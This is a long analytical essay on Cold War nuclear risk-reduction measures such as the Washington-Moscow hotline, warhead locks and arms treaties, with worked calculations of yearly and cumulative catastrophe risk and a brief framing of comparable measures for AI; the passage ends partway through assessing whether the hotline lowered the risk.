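# Cold War measures that lowered the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe, and their counterparts for AI

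## How a nuclear war could have started, and what was done about it

From 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to make nuclear war less likely without giving up their nuclear weapons. They set up a direct line between their capitals, put coded locks on warheads, agreed rules for warships that met at sea, and gave each other notice of missile tests and large exercises. Later they lowered the alert levels of some forces and cut their arsenals. Most of these steps were meant to prevent a war that neither government wanted. Researchers and officials have since proposed similar steps for artificial intelligence (AI). Judging either set requires knowing how a nuclear catastrophe, meaning nuclear use on a scale that kills millions, could have come about.

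### How a nuclear force works

The warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. Conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. In a hydrogen bomb that first explosion sets off a second, much larger one. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1952, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, analysts at RAND, the US Air Force's research arm, considered ones with the force of one million to 25 million tons. They concluded that if both sides used them against cities on a large scale, it would be national suicide for both, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (William Burr, 2020).

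Bombers, land-based missiles and submarines carry the warheads. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, but it is easy to destroy on the runway. A long-range land-based missile arrives in about half an hour and nobody can recall it. It usually sits in a silo whose position the enemy knows. A submarine at sea is hard to find, and a 1950s US Navy study rated the nuclear-powered submarine as the only missile launcher sure to survive in small numbers.

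Ground radars warn of a missile attack by detecting warheads in flight, and since the 1970s satellites have also been able to detect the heat of a rocket as it launches. Officers at a command post judge the signals and pass them up to the national leader, who alone can normally give the order to fire. In the United States, President Truman reserved that decision for the president, and later presidents came to travel with a briefcase of war plans and emergency papers. There were exceptions to the president's sole control, because the briefcase that President Eisenhower's staff showed John F. Kennedy in January 1961 contained advance authorisations for the use of atomic weapons, so that, as Burr quotes the record, "the U.S. could not be caught by surprise."

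Fear of a surprise attack shaped the whole system, because a country that fires first can destroy some of the enemy's bombers and missiles before they take off. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force in the 1950s, based his plans on this. In one speech he described an immediate attack on 954 targets, including bomber bases, command centres and weapon stores. A government facing such a plan might lose any weapons it held back in a crisis.

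A small calculation shows why this is dangerous even if nobody wants war. Suppose a leader puts the probability of an imminent attack at p. Let S be the loss from waiting and being hit first, and F the loss from a war in which the leader fires first. Firing brings a certain loss of F, while waiting brings an expected loss of p × S, so firing looks like the lesser evil when p is greater than F/S. If firing first would halve the loss, F/S is 0.5, and a leader who is 60% sure of an attack has a reason to fire. If both sides keep enough weapons on submarines that no first strike can reach, F is almost as large as S, and a leader would have to be nearly certain of an attack before firing made sense. Real leaders surely didn't do this calculation, and it ignores the value of waiting ten minutes for better information. But each side also knows that the other faces the same choice, which raises p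 on both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The pressure to fire quickly is greatest under launch on warning, a policy in which a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. This protects the missiles, but it leaves a leader only minutes to find out whether the report is true.

### Four routes to catastrophe

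The first route is deliberate attack, in which a government starts a nuclear war while correctly understanding what the other side is doing. American planners prepared to use the bomb early in a war while the United States still had a monopoly on it. Burr describes the war plan of early 1949, under which bombers would have dropped 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. A military panel doubted that this would make the Soviet Union give in, but still favoured striking early. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, choosing to start a nuclear war became much harder to justify. Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes the later view that any nuclear war would probably result from accident, misperception or miscommunication.

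An inadvertent war is one that leaders start deliberately because they wrongly believe they are under attack or soon will be. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning system, which showed it as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no attack. During a crisis, they might have found the warning harder to dismiss.

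A nuclear weapon could have exploded by accident, without anyone deciding to use it. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The fall triggered most of the arming steps on one of them. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapon's electrical parts, later judged that one low-voltage switch had prevented a full explosion.

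Unauthorised use means firing or detonating a nuclear weapon without a legal order. In late October 1962, while American destroyers were harassing the Soviet submarine B-130 near Cuba, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including a nuclear one. The officer in charge of the nuclear weapon objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, because the blast would have destroyed the submarine too. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) retells the story and presents the order as a show for the Communist Party's political officer on board. This was therefore probably not a close call, although the barrier to using the weapon was one man's objection.

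The larger danger from a single bomb in North Carolina or a single torpedo in the Atlantic was the response, since the explosion alone would not have killed millions. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and American aircraft carriers in the area carried nuclear depth charges. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), James Scouras counts even small nuclear wars as part of the catastrophic risk because they make larger ones more likely.

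### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began in July 1962, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, secretly agreed to place Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had tried to invade the island by proxy the year before. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. The U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* recounts what followed. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike and then an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" when he announced it on 22 October. Two days later the American bomber command went to the alert level just below war. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev also demanded that American missiles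 leave Turkey, and a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and ignored the demand about Turkey, but his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles there would be removed too. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October.

While the leaders bargained, American ships and aircraft were hunting four Soviet submarines in the Atlantic, unaware that each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, destroyers dropped small practice charges around one of them, B-59, to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board, remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting one after another. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he recalls that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, shouted that war might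 already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers, including the brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the scare came after B-59 surfaced. In his account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), searchlights and low-flying aircraft convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo crew. Unlike Orlov and Ketov, Arkhipov was on the conning tower, but his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, doesn't mention a nuclear order or any role of his own in stopping one. He said only that a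 captain could have dived by instinct and thought the firing around him meant war. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders do not believe Savitsky gave the order Orlov describes. An account carried by George Mason University treats the order as fact and says that very good luck prevented a world war.

The testimony supports a weaker claim. An exhausted captain may well have called for the weapon in a moment of panic, but the witnesses disagree about when, and he does not persist in any account. Accounts of his orders also conflict. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, whose interviews brought out much of the story, wrote that only the defence minister could authorise the use of nuclear torpedoes. Jan Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, finds this more credible than a rival version in which captains could fire them if the Americans attacked. But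 the National Security Archive (2012) reports oral instructions to fire them if an attack had holed the hull. If Mozgovoi is right, a shot from B-59 would have been unauthorised use. Under the oral instructions, a captain who mistook practice charges for an attack might have believed his orders allowed him to fire, and the case would look more like inadvertent war, started by a junior commander instead of a head of government.

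B-59's captain may not have known that the explosions were signals to surface. Washington had told Moscow on 23 October how it would signal submarines. Drent writes that the captain had received the procedure, but the Soviet commanders said in later interviews that they never did. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident, with the crew exhausted and the equipment failing. The lines of authority seem to have been clearer ashore. Historians excerpted in Current (2023) write that Soviet troops in Cuba had no advance authority to launch nuclear missiles at the United States.

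### The measures

Both governments came out of the crisis frightened, and aware that messages between them had at times taken hours. In December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link, in a paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The hotline agreement of June 1963 was, according to Miller, the first arms control agreement between the two countries. The main steps that followed, together with locks that the United States had begun to order before the crisis, were these:

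| Measure | Date | Parties | Route it was meant to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links (coded locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority) | From 1962 | United States, first for weapons in Europe | Unauthorised use |
| Hotline | 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Inadvertent war |
| Numerical safety standards for warhead design | 1968 | United States | Accidental detonation |
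| End of routine alert flights with nuclear bombs on board | 1968 | United States | Accidental detonation |
| Accidents agreement (safeguards, and notice of incidents and some missile launches) | 1971 | United States, Soviet Union | Accidental detonation, unauthorised use, and inadvertent war after either |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Inadvertent war |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Deliberate attack; inadvertent war |
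| Advance notice of long-range missile launches | 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | Inadvertent war |
| Advance notice of major strategic exercises | 1989 | United States, Soviet Union | Inadvertent war |
| START I, a treaty cutting long-range weapons | 1991 | United States, Soviet Union | Deliberate attack |
| Bombers and some missiles off alert; withdrawal of many short-range weapons | 1991 | United States and Soviet Union, by parallel announcements | Inadvertent war; unauthorised use; accidental detonation |
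| New START, a further limit on long-range weapons | 2010 | United States, Russia | Deliberate attack |

Inadvertent war comes up more often than any other route. Several of the remedies for it are confidence-building measures, which limit misunderstanding by exchanging information or setting rules of conduct, without changing the weapons themselves. The governments relied mainly on deterrence, the threat of a devastating reply, to prevent deliberate attack. This reliance on deterrence makes the treaties at the foot of the table harder to assess than the locks. Scouras points out that cuts which make a nuclear war less destructive might also make leaders more willing to risk one, and that nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger. A better lock on a warhead does not raise this problem, as long as it does not block a lawful order.

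It is unclear how far these measures lowered the yearly risk, which is the probability that a nuclear catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. There has been no such catastrophe, either before 1962 or since, so counting them can't show how much the risk fell, and expert guesses at the chance of nuclear use differ enormously.

The other question is whether similar measures for AI, such as warning channels, access locks and limits on compute, could keep the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe low enough for people to live with indefinitely. An AI catastrophe is an event in which the misuse, failure or uncontrolled action of AI systems kills millions of people or does comparable harm. Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model, counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI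 agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

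## How a yearly risk adds up over decades

An estimate of the risk of nuclear war must cover a stated period, because a 1% chance over the next year is far more dangerous than a 1% chance over the next century. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University course handout by the electrical engineer Martin Hellman, therefore states the risk per year. A short formula converts a yearly risk into a cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe over a longer period.

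### Constant risk

Let p be the yearly risk, and suppose for now that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − p. To get through two years, the world has to survive the first and then survive the second, which has a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p). Over T years this becomes:

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p)^T

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the cumulative risk is 63%.

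| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the right total when that total is small. It overstates larger totals. For example, a 1% yearly risk does not add up to 100% over a hundred years.

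Scouras points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if the risk never decreases, but this can take a very long time. The cumulative risk reaches 50% after 69 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and after about 6,900 years if it is 0.01%.

The actual yearly risk has varied sharply. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. He still uses a constant figure for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. This simplification makes little difference to the cumulative risk. Ten years at 1% give a cumulative risk of 9.6%, while one year at 10% and nine years with no risk give 10%. So p can be an average over calm and dangerous years, as long as that average has no lasting trend.

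### Falling risk

Suppose instead that the risk is 1% in the first year and then shrinks by 5% every year, to 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is the product

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0095) × (1 − 0.009025) × …

If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The chance of never having a catastrophe is the product of the yearly chances of avoiding one. For small risks, this product is close to e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so the total risk for all time is about 18%. About half of the 0.2 comes from the first 14 years, and almost none of it comes after the first century.

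If the risk of catastrophe is p in the first year and shrinks by a proportion d each year, the chance that one ever happens is roughly 1 − e^(−p/d). With a first-year risk of 1%, that chance is 9.5% if the risk falls by 10% a year, 39% if it falls by 2%, and 63% if it falls by 1%.

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) analysed this kind of model, with a starting probability and a yearly reduction factor. It found that if the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. War becomes certain in the long run if the risk never falls, and also if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose a yearly risk of 1% falls by 5% after the first year, and each later percentage fall is a tenth smaller than the one before: 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The risk keeps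 falling but levels off at about 0.6% a year, and a risk that stays near that level eventually makes war certain.

A measure that governments adopt once, such as a hotline or a lock, may lower the yearly risk when it comes into use, but it won't keep lowering it each year. If a package of such measures cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% and nothing else changed, the cumulative risk over a century would be 39% instead of 63%, and the time until a catastrophe was as likely as not to have happened would double to about 138 years. To keep the cumulative risk from eventually approaching 100%, governments would have to keep finding improvements, or political relations would have to keep improving.

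Avenhaus and colleagues emphasize the reduction factor over the starting probability. In the rough formula above, halving p does as much good as doubling d, but if d is zero, any starting risk above zero makes war certain eventually. Even a shrinking risk can add up to a high total, though. A risk that starts at 5% and shrinks by 5% a year gives a 64% chance of war over all time, whereas a constant risk of 0.01% a year, though it never falls, gives less than a 10% chance over a thousand years. For any period that people can plan for, the level of the risk may matter more than whether it is falling.

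### Several routes at once

The yearly risk is the total of the risks from each route to catastrophe. Within one route, the probabilities of the steps multiply. Hellman illustrates this with the Concorde airliner that crashed in July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Preventing any one of these steps would have prevented that crash, but it would not have prevented a crash caused by the cracked wings or engine faults that inspectors had also found in the fleet.

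The yearly probabilities of catastrophe by different routes roughly add. In an invented example, crises between governments carry a yearly risk of 0.6%, false alarms 0.3% and unauthorised use 0.1%, for a sum of 1%. The crisis figure might come from one serious crisis every 50 years, or 2% a year, multiplied by a 30% chance that such a crisis ends in catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the exact total is 1 − (0.994 × 0.997 × 0.999), or 0.997%, so simple addition is accurate enough.

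| Measure | Yearly total | Cumulative risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 63% |
| A lock that removes 90% of unauthorised use | 0.91% | 60% |
| A measure that halves the risk from crises | 0.70% | 50% |
| Complete removal of false alarms and unauthorised use | 0.60% | 45% |

The lock works very well against the risk it addresses but barely lowers the total yearly risk. Even perfect locks combined with perfect warning systems could not bring the yearly risk below 0.6%, because the largest route to catastrophe that they leave untreated accounts for that much. The lock is still worth having because it lowers the cumulative risk over a century by more than three percentage points, which is a great deal when the catastrophe would kill millions, and installing it may be much easier than reducing the number of crises.

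The risks from different routes to catastrophe also add up. In 2008 Hellman published an analysis of just one way deterrence could fail, so he described the result as a lower bound.

Real routes also interact. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* sets out 14 interrelated scenarios, which differ in factors such as whether a crisis or a conventional war came first and whether a false alarm played a part. In the invented example, suppose two-thirds of the false-alarm risk comes from alarms during crises. Halving the number of crises would then remove 0.3 percentage points from the crisis route and another 0.1 from the false-alarm route, leaving a total of 0.6% instead of 0.7%. Interactions can also weaken a measure. According to the Stanford University handout, officials would probably remove the locks on warheads if fighting seemed imminent, so the protection might be missing in the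 weeks when it was most needed.

### When nobody knows the yearly risk

So far this section has treated p as known, but Scouras reports a survey in which experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years anywhere from 0 to 100%. Repeated trials can't resolve this disagreement. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that establishing a chance of around 1% might take a thousand trials and at least ten occurrences. For a catastrophe on this scale, he argued, people have to rely on indirect evidence and reasoning.

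Uncertainty about the yearly risk changes the long-run odds even when the average estimate stays the same. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the cumulative risk over a century is 47%, lower than the 63% that a known 1% would give. Over a thousand years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 23,000 with a known risk of 1%, but 18% with the uncertain risk. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the yearly risk is 0.1%. Over ten years the uncertainty makes almost no difference.

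Someone with these beliefs still has reason to worry, because they have an even chance of living in the more dangerous world, where the cumulative risk over a century is 85%. Finding out which world we live in would be very valuable, and so would a measure that worked mainly in the dangerous one.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is initially judged equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average estimate is 1%. After sixty years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower risk to about 75% and cuts the average estimate to about 0.55%, even if the actual risk has not changed. An estimate of nuclear risk may therefore fall over the decades simply because no war has occurred, and such a fall is not evidence that the hotline and the locks reduced the risk.

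### State risks and transition risks

These calculations all assume that the danger is present every year. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk, which comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent in it. The standard example is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, calls this second kind a "step risk" in his book *Superintelligence*.

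If s is the chance that a transition goes wrong, and people spend T years in a situation with yearly risk p before attempting it, the overall risk is

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − p)^T

With a yearly state risk of 0.1%, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. If the transition would carry a 10% risk today, the delay is worth it only if people can use those years to bring that risk below about 9%. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom considers the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk from AI. This is a large part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

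Living with nuclear weapons is mostly a state risk, but AI is harder to classify. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which fits a danger that arises when AI systems overtake human abilities and ends once people have learned to control them. But if criminals or governments could use widely available AI models to kill millions, the danger would return every year. A yearly limit suits that recurring danger, while the main question for a step risk is how safely the transition goes.

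In his book *The Precipice*, Ord compares humanity's situation to crossing a narrow ledge. He told Fitch that the task is to reach "existential security", which means escaping the current risks and building lasting safeguards against later ones. On this view, a substantial yearly risk might be bearable for a while because the dangerous period is supposed to end. If the danger is instead managed indefinitely, the yearly risk must be much lower.

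### How low is low enough

Two former US defence secretaries disagreed about whether nuclear weapons could meet such a standard. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, quotes James Schlesinger, who expected to need a nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who held the post during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that the "indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".

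To make the dispute concrete, let C be the highest cumulative risk that people would accept over a century. The highest acceptable yearly risk is then

1 − (1 − C)^(1/100)

which for small C is close to C/100. Accepting 10% a century allows a yearly risk of about 0.1%, and accepting 1% allows 0.01%. A risk is low enough for indefinite management if it is below this yearly limit and there is good reason to expect it to stay there. Ten centuries at 1% each still add up to 9.6%, so even a strict limit passes some danger on to later generations.

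C can't be worked out by arithmetic. Hellman suggests that the acceptable yearly risk might fall over time, because people might accept a risk for a decade that they would not accept for a century. By that reasoning, a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 1% over ten years, could be tolerable temporarily but far too high permanently.

In the Stanford University handout, Hellman compares full-scale nuclear war, which he assumes would kill most people, with nuclear power plant failures and skydiving. He uses a design standard for modern nuclear plants of at most one catastrophic failure in a million years, and a skydiving death rate of one in 100,000 jumps.

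| Yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war | Nuclear plants around one's home town with the same risk | Skydiving with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Three times a day |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Twice a week |
| 0.01% | 100 | Once a month |
| 0.001% | 10 | Once a year |

He suspects that the vast majority of people would accept a risk of no more than 0.01% a year, and that most would demand less. This is a guess about public opinion. A yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to about 1% over a century.

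In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied a stricter standard from a 1957 Sandia report on accidental nuclear explosions, which held that expected American deaths from such accidents each year should not exceed deaths from natural disasters. For full-scale nuclear war, he calculated a limit of about 0.0005% a year, or once in 200,000 years. If a war would kill 100 million Americans, for example, the expected toll at that limit is 500 a year. Hellman also says that a risk as low as that of an extinction-level asteroid strike, about once in 100 million years, would clearly be acceptable.

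These comparisons have weaknesses. The reactor figure is a design goal, and Hellman leaves out Chernobyl because the plant had no containment vessel. Skydivers choose to jump, and their deaths don't threaten the rest of the world. More importantly, reactor standards assume that society can get its electricity in other ways, while eliminating nuclear weapons might bring back a different danger. Scouras notes that some scholars argue these weapons have saved many lives by preventing large conventional wars. Suppose they prevent one war per century that would kill 50 million people, and that a nuclear war would kill a billion. Counting deaths alone, the weapons would save more lives than they took if the yearly risk stayed below 0.05%, five times the limit that Hellman thinks most people would accept. But Scouras judges that a nuclear war could also set civilisation back centuries, which a count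 of deaths leaves out.

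## The hotline between Washington and Moscow

On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent a message of about 3,000 words offering to take his missiles out of Cuba. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the blog Electrospaces. To save time, both leaders ended up communicating through the news media.

Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed a direct link in 1958, four years before the crisis. American military officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs. In 1962 both governments included a link in their draft disarmament treaties, but the Soviet Union would not agree to it separately from the rest of its programme. After the crisis the United States proposed the link as a separate measure, and Moscow accepted in April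 1963.

### How a message travelled

The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the two governments signed on 20 June 1963 is a few sentences long, with a technical annex. It makes each government responsible for keeping its end of the link running and delivering messages promptly to its leader. The annex provides for two terminals with teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own traffic and served as a backup. A bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

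The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Early proposals were for a telephone, but officials feared that speech would lead to outbursts, clumsy phrases, mistranslations and hasty decisions, as Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Strong encryption of speech was also hardly possible at the time. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so the two governments exchanged four American teleprinters for four Soviet ones.

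To encrypt a message, a machine combined it with a tape of random characters as long as the message. Operators used each tape once and then destroyed it, which made the code unbreakable if nobody made a mistake. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. The machines were a Norwegian commercial model, so neither side had to reveal its own ciphers.

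A Soviet message probably began in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Operators in Moscow typed it in Russian, and it came out in a command centre in the Pentagon's basement. The staff there locked the doors and then took orders only from the president. An officer serving as presidential translator read the text. If it was urgent, he telephoned the president and translated it aloud. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation, and State Department translators later helped with a final version. The president had to approve any reply. Between real messages, the operators tested the line every hour, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd ones, by sending poems, stories and other non-political texts.

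The teleprinters handled 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's 3,000-word message would have taken about 45 minutes to send. Reading, thinking and drafting a reply took longer than transmission. The Johnson presidential library's note on Soviet premier Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967) gives 8:57 as the time of President Johnson's answer, 70 minutes after the message left Moscow. That morning Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon, not the White House, and had technicians extend it.

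### Upgrades and present state

A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which entered service in January 1978. The cable remained as a backup and the radio circuit closed. In 1984 the two sides agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and photographs. The teleprinters went out of use in 1988. Since 2008 the link has carried e-mail, with a chat function for the operators. The presidents have a separate telephone line for routine calls.

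It is unclear whether the link still works. Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use* (2024) reported the Kremlin's statement in November 2024, a day after President Putin lowered the Russian threshold for nuclear use. The Star (2024) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that the presidents now have a different protected channel with video, though they had not used it lately. Moskva 24's *Hotlines between Russia and the US continue to work* (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry said in June 2026 that hotlines with the United States were still working. These statements can all be true, because a line can pass its hourly tests without leaders using it, and the ministry may have meant other lines between the two countries.

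### June 1967

Israel and its Arab neighbours fought the Six-Day War from 5 to 10 June 1967. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria. Scholars can readily consult only the hotline messages from that week, although Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which the hotline was used during the Cold War.

Popular histories and the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* say the United States first used the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* calls Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one. Short notices or greetings may have gone over the line earlier, but the official record has no crisis exchange before that date.

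The hotline was not used for more than three weeks before the Six-Day War, while Egypt expelled UN troops from the Sinai and closed Israel's route to the Red Sea. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters in late May, but through ordinary diplomatic channels. The Americans wrote first on the morning the fighting began, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent a message to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, through the American embassy in Moscow at 5:25 a.m. Washington time. Kosygin's hotline message reached Washington at 7:59. In it, he called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence on Israel.

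Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted this message before the war began, perhaps to gain time for its allies. The message did not address Rusk's proposal to work through the UN, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and said it might soon be needed. Simon and Simon concede, however, that the Soviet leaders may not have known how far the fighting had spread.

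On 6 June Johnson complained over the hotline that Soviet media were accusing the United States of taking part in the war. American diplomats had already made the same complaint through ordinary channels, with little effect. American carriers were staying well away from the fighting, and Johnson told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that no American aircraft had joined the attacks on Egypt, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so the Americans kept arguing against an accusation that Moscow had dropped.

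The most useful message came two days later. Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American spy ship, off the Egyptian coast, and the carrier Saratoga received orders to send eight aircraft. Soviet commanders were watching the American fleet and might have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline what the aircraft were for. Jewish Virtual Library's *The USS Liberty Incident* records that the State Department also cabled the news to its Moscow embassy. Soviet diplomats in Washington heard it too, but Kosygin learned of the attack from the hotline. He passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

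On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin warned Johnson that if the fighting did not stop within hours the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", and that a clash might lead to "a grave catastrophe". The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threats in return and said that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast as a show of resolve. Kosygin objected that reports from Syria did not support what Johnson was telling him. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted and was ready to halt.

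A popular account soon distorted these events. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) relays a magazine story that the leaders used the line five times and that Moscow indicated it was ready to risk nuclear war. Moscow did threaten military action, but the leaders used the line more often than the story says. The State Department counts 20 messages. Simon and Simon count 19 between the leaders, because the other was a telegram from Rusk to Gromyko that was sent again by hotline. Most of the messages concerned the cease-fire, not fleet movements, as other accounts claim.

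Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, using it to inform, bargain, blame and threaten. They also found that a fast link between leaders did little good when the diplomats lagged behind. On 6 June, Moscow sent Johnson the Politburo's terms about ten hours after the Politburo had decided on them, and the Soviet negotiator in New York was still waiting for new instructions. On 10 June, a Soviet intelligence officer was to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to intervention, but the leaders finished their exchange before the lunch.

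### 1971, 1973 and 1979

During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, Nixon pressed Moscow to help end the fighting "to avoid consequences neither of us want" (*Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). A handwritten note on the document shows that it was sent by hotline. Moscow's reply arrived at 5 a.m. the next day, saying only that it was still clarifying the situation in India (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, 1971). Nixon's aide Alexander Haig, who had helped draft the president's message, remarked that they were "still in a holding pattern".

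The evidence for later uses is thinner.

| Date | Message | Channel and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 May 1967 | Letters between Kosygin and Johnson | Ordinary diplomatic channels |
| 5 June 1967 | Rusk to Gromyko | American embassy in Moscow; sent again by hotline |
| 5 June 1967 | Kosygin's first message to Johnson | Hotline; text published |
| 8 June 1967 | Johnson's notice about the Liberty | Hotline, with parallel notice through both embassies |
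| 10 June 1967 | Kosygin's threat and Johnson's replies | Hotline; texts published |
| 12–13 December 1971 | Nixon's message and the Soviet reply | Hotline; texts published |
| October 1973 | Unspecified messages during the Arab-Israeli war | Hotline, according to an official American summary that quotes none |
| After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 | President Carter's protest | Hotline, by Carter's own claim, which Miller reports at second hand |

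Under a 1985 presidential directive, officials need the president's permission to reveal even that the line has carried a message. The Arms Control Association notes that neither government has published a list of the times it has been used.

### Did it lower the risk?

The hotline can prevent inadvertent war only by changing what a leader believes. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at 30%. Suppose also that a government with no plan to attack would send a reassuring message nine times out of ten. If a government preparing an attack would send the same message just as often, receiving it leaves the leader's estimate at 30%. If an attacker would send it only one time in ten, the estimate falls below 5%.

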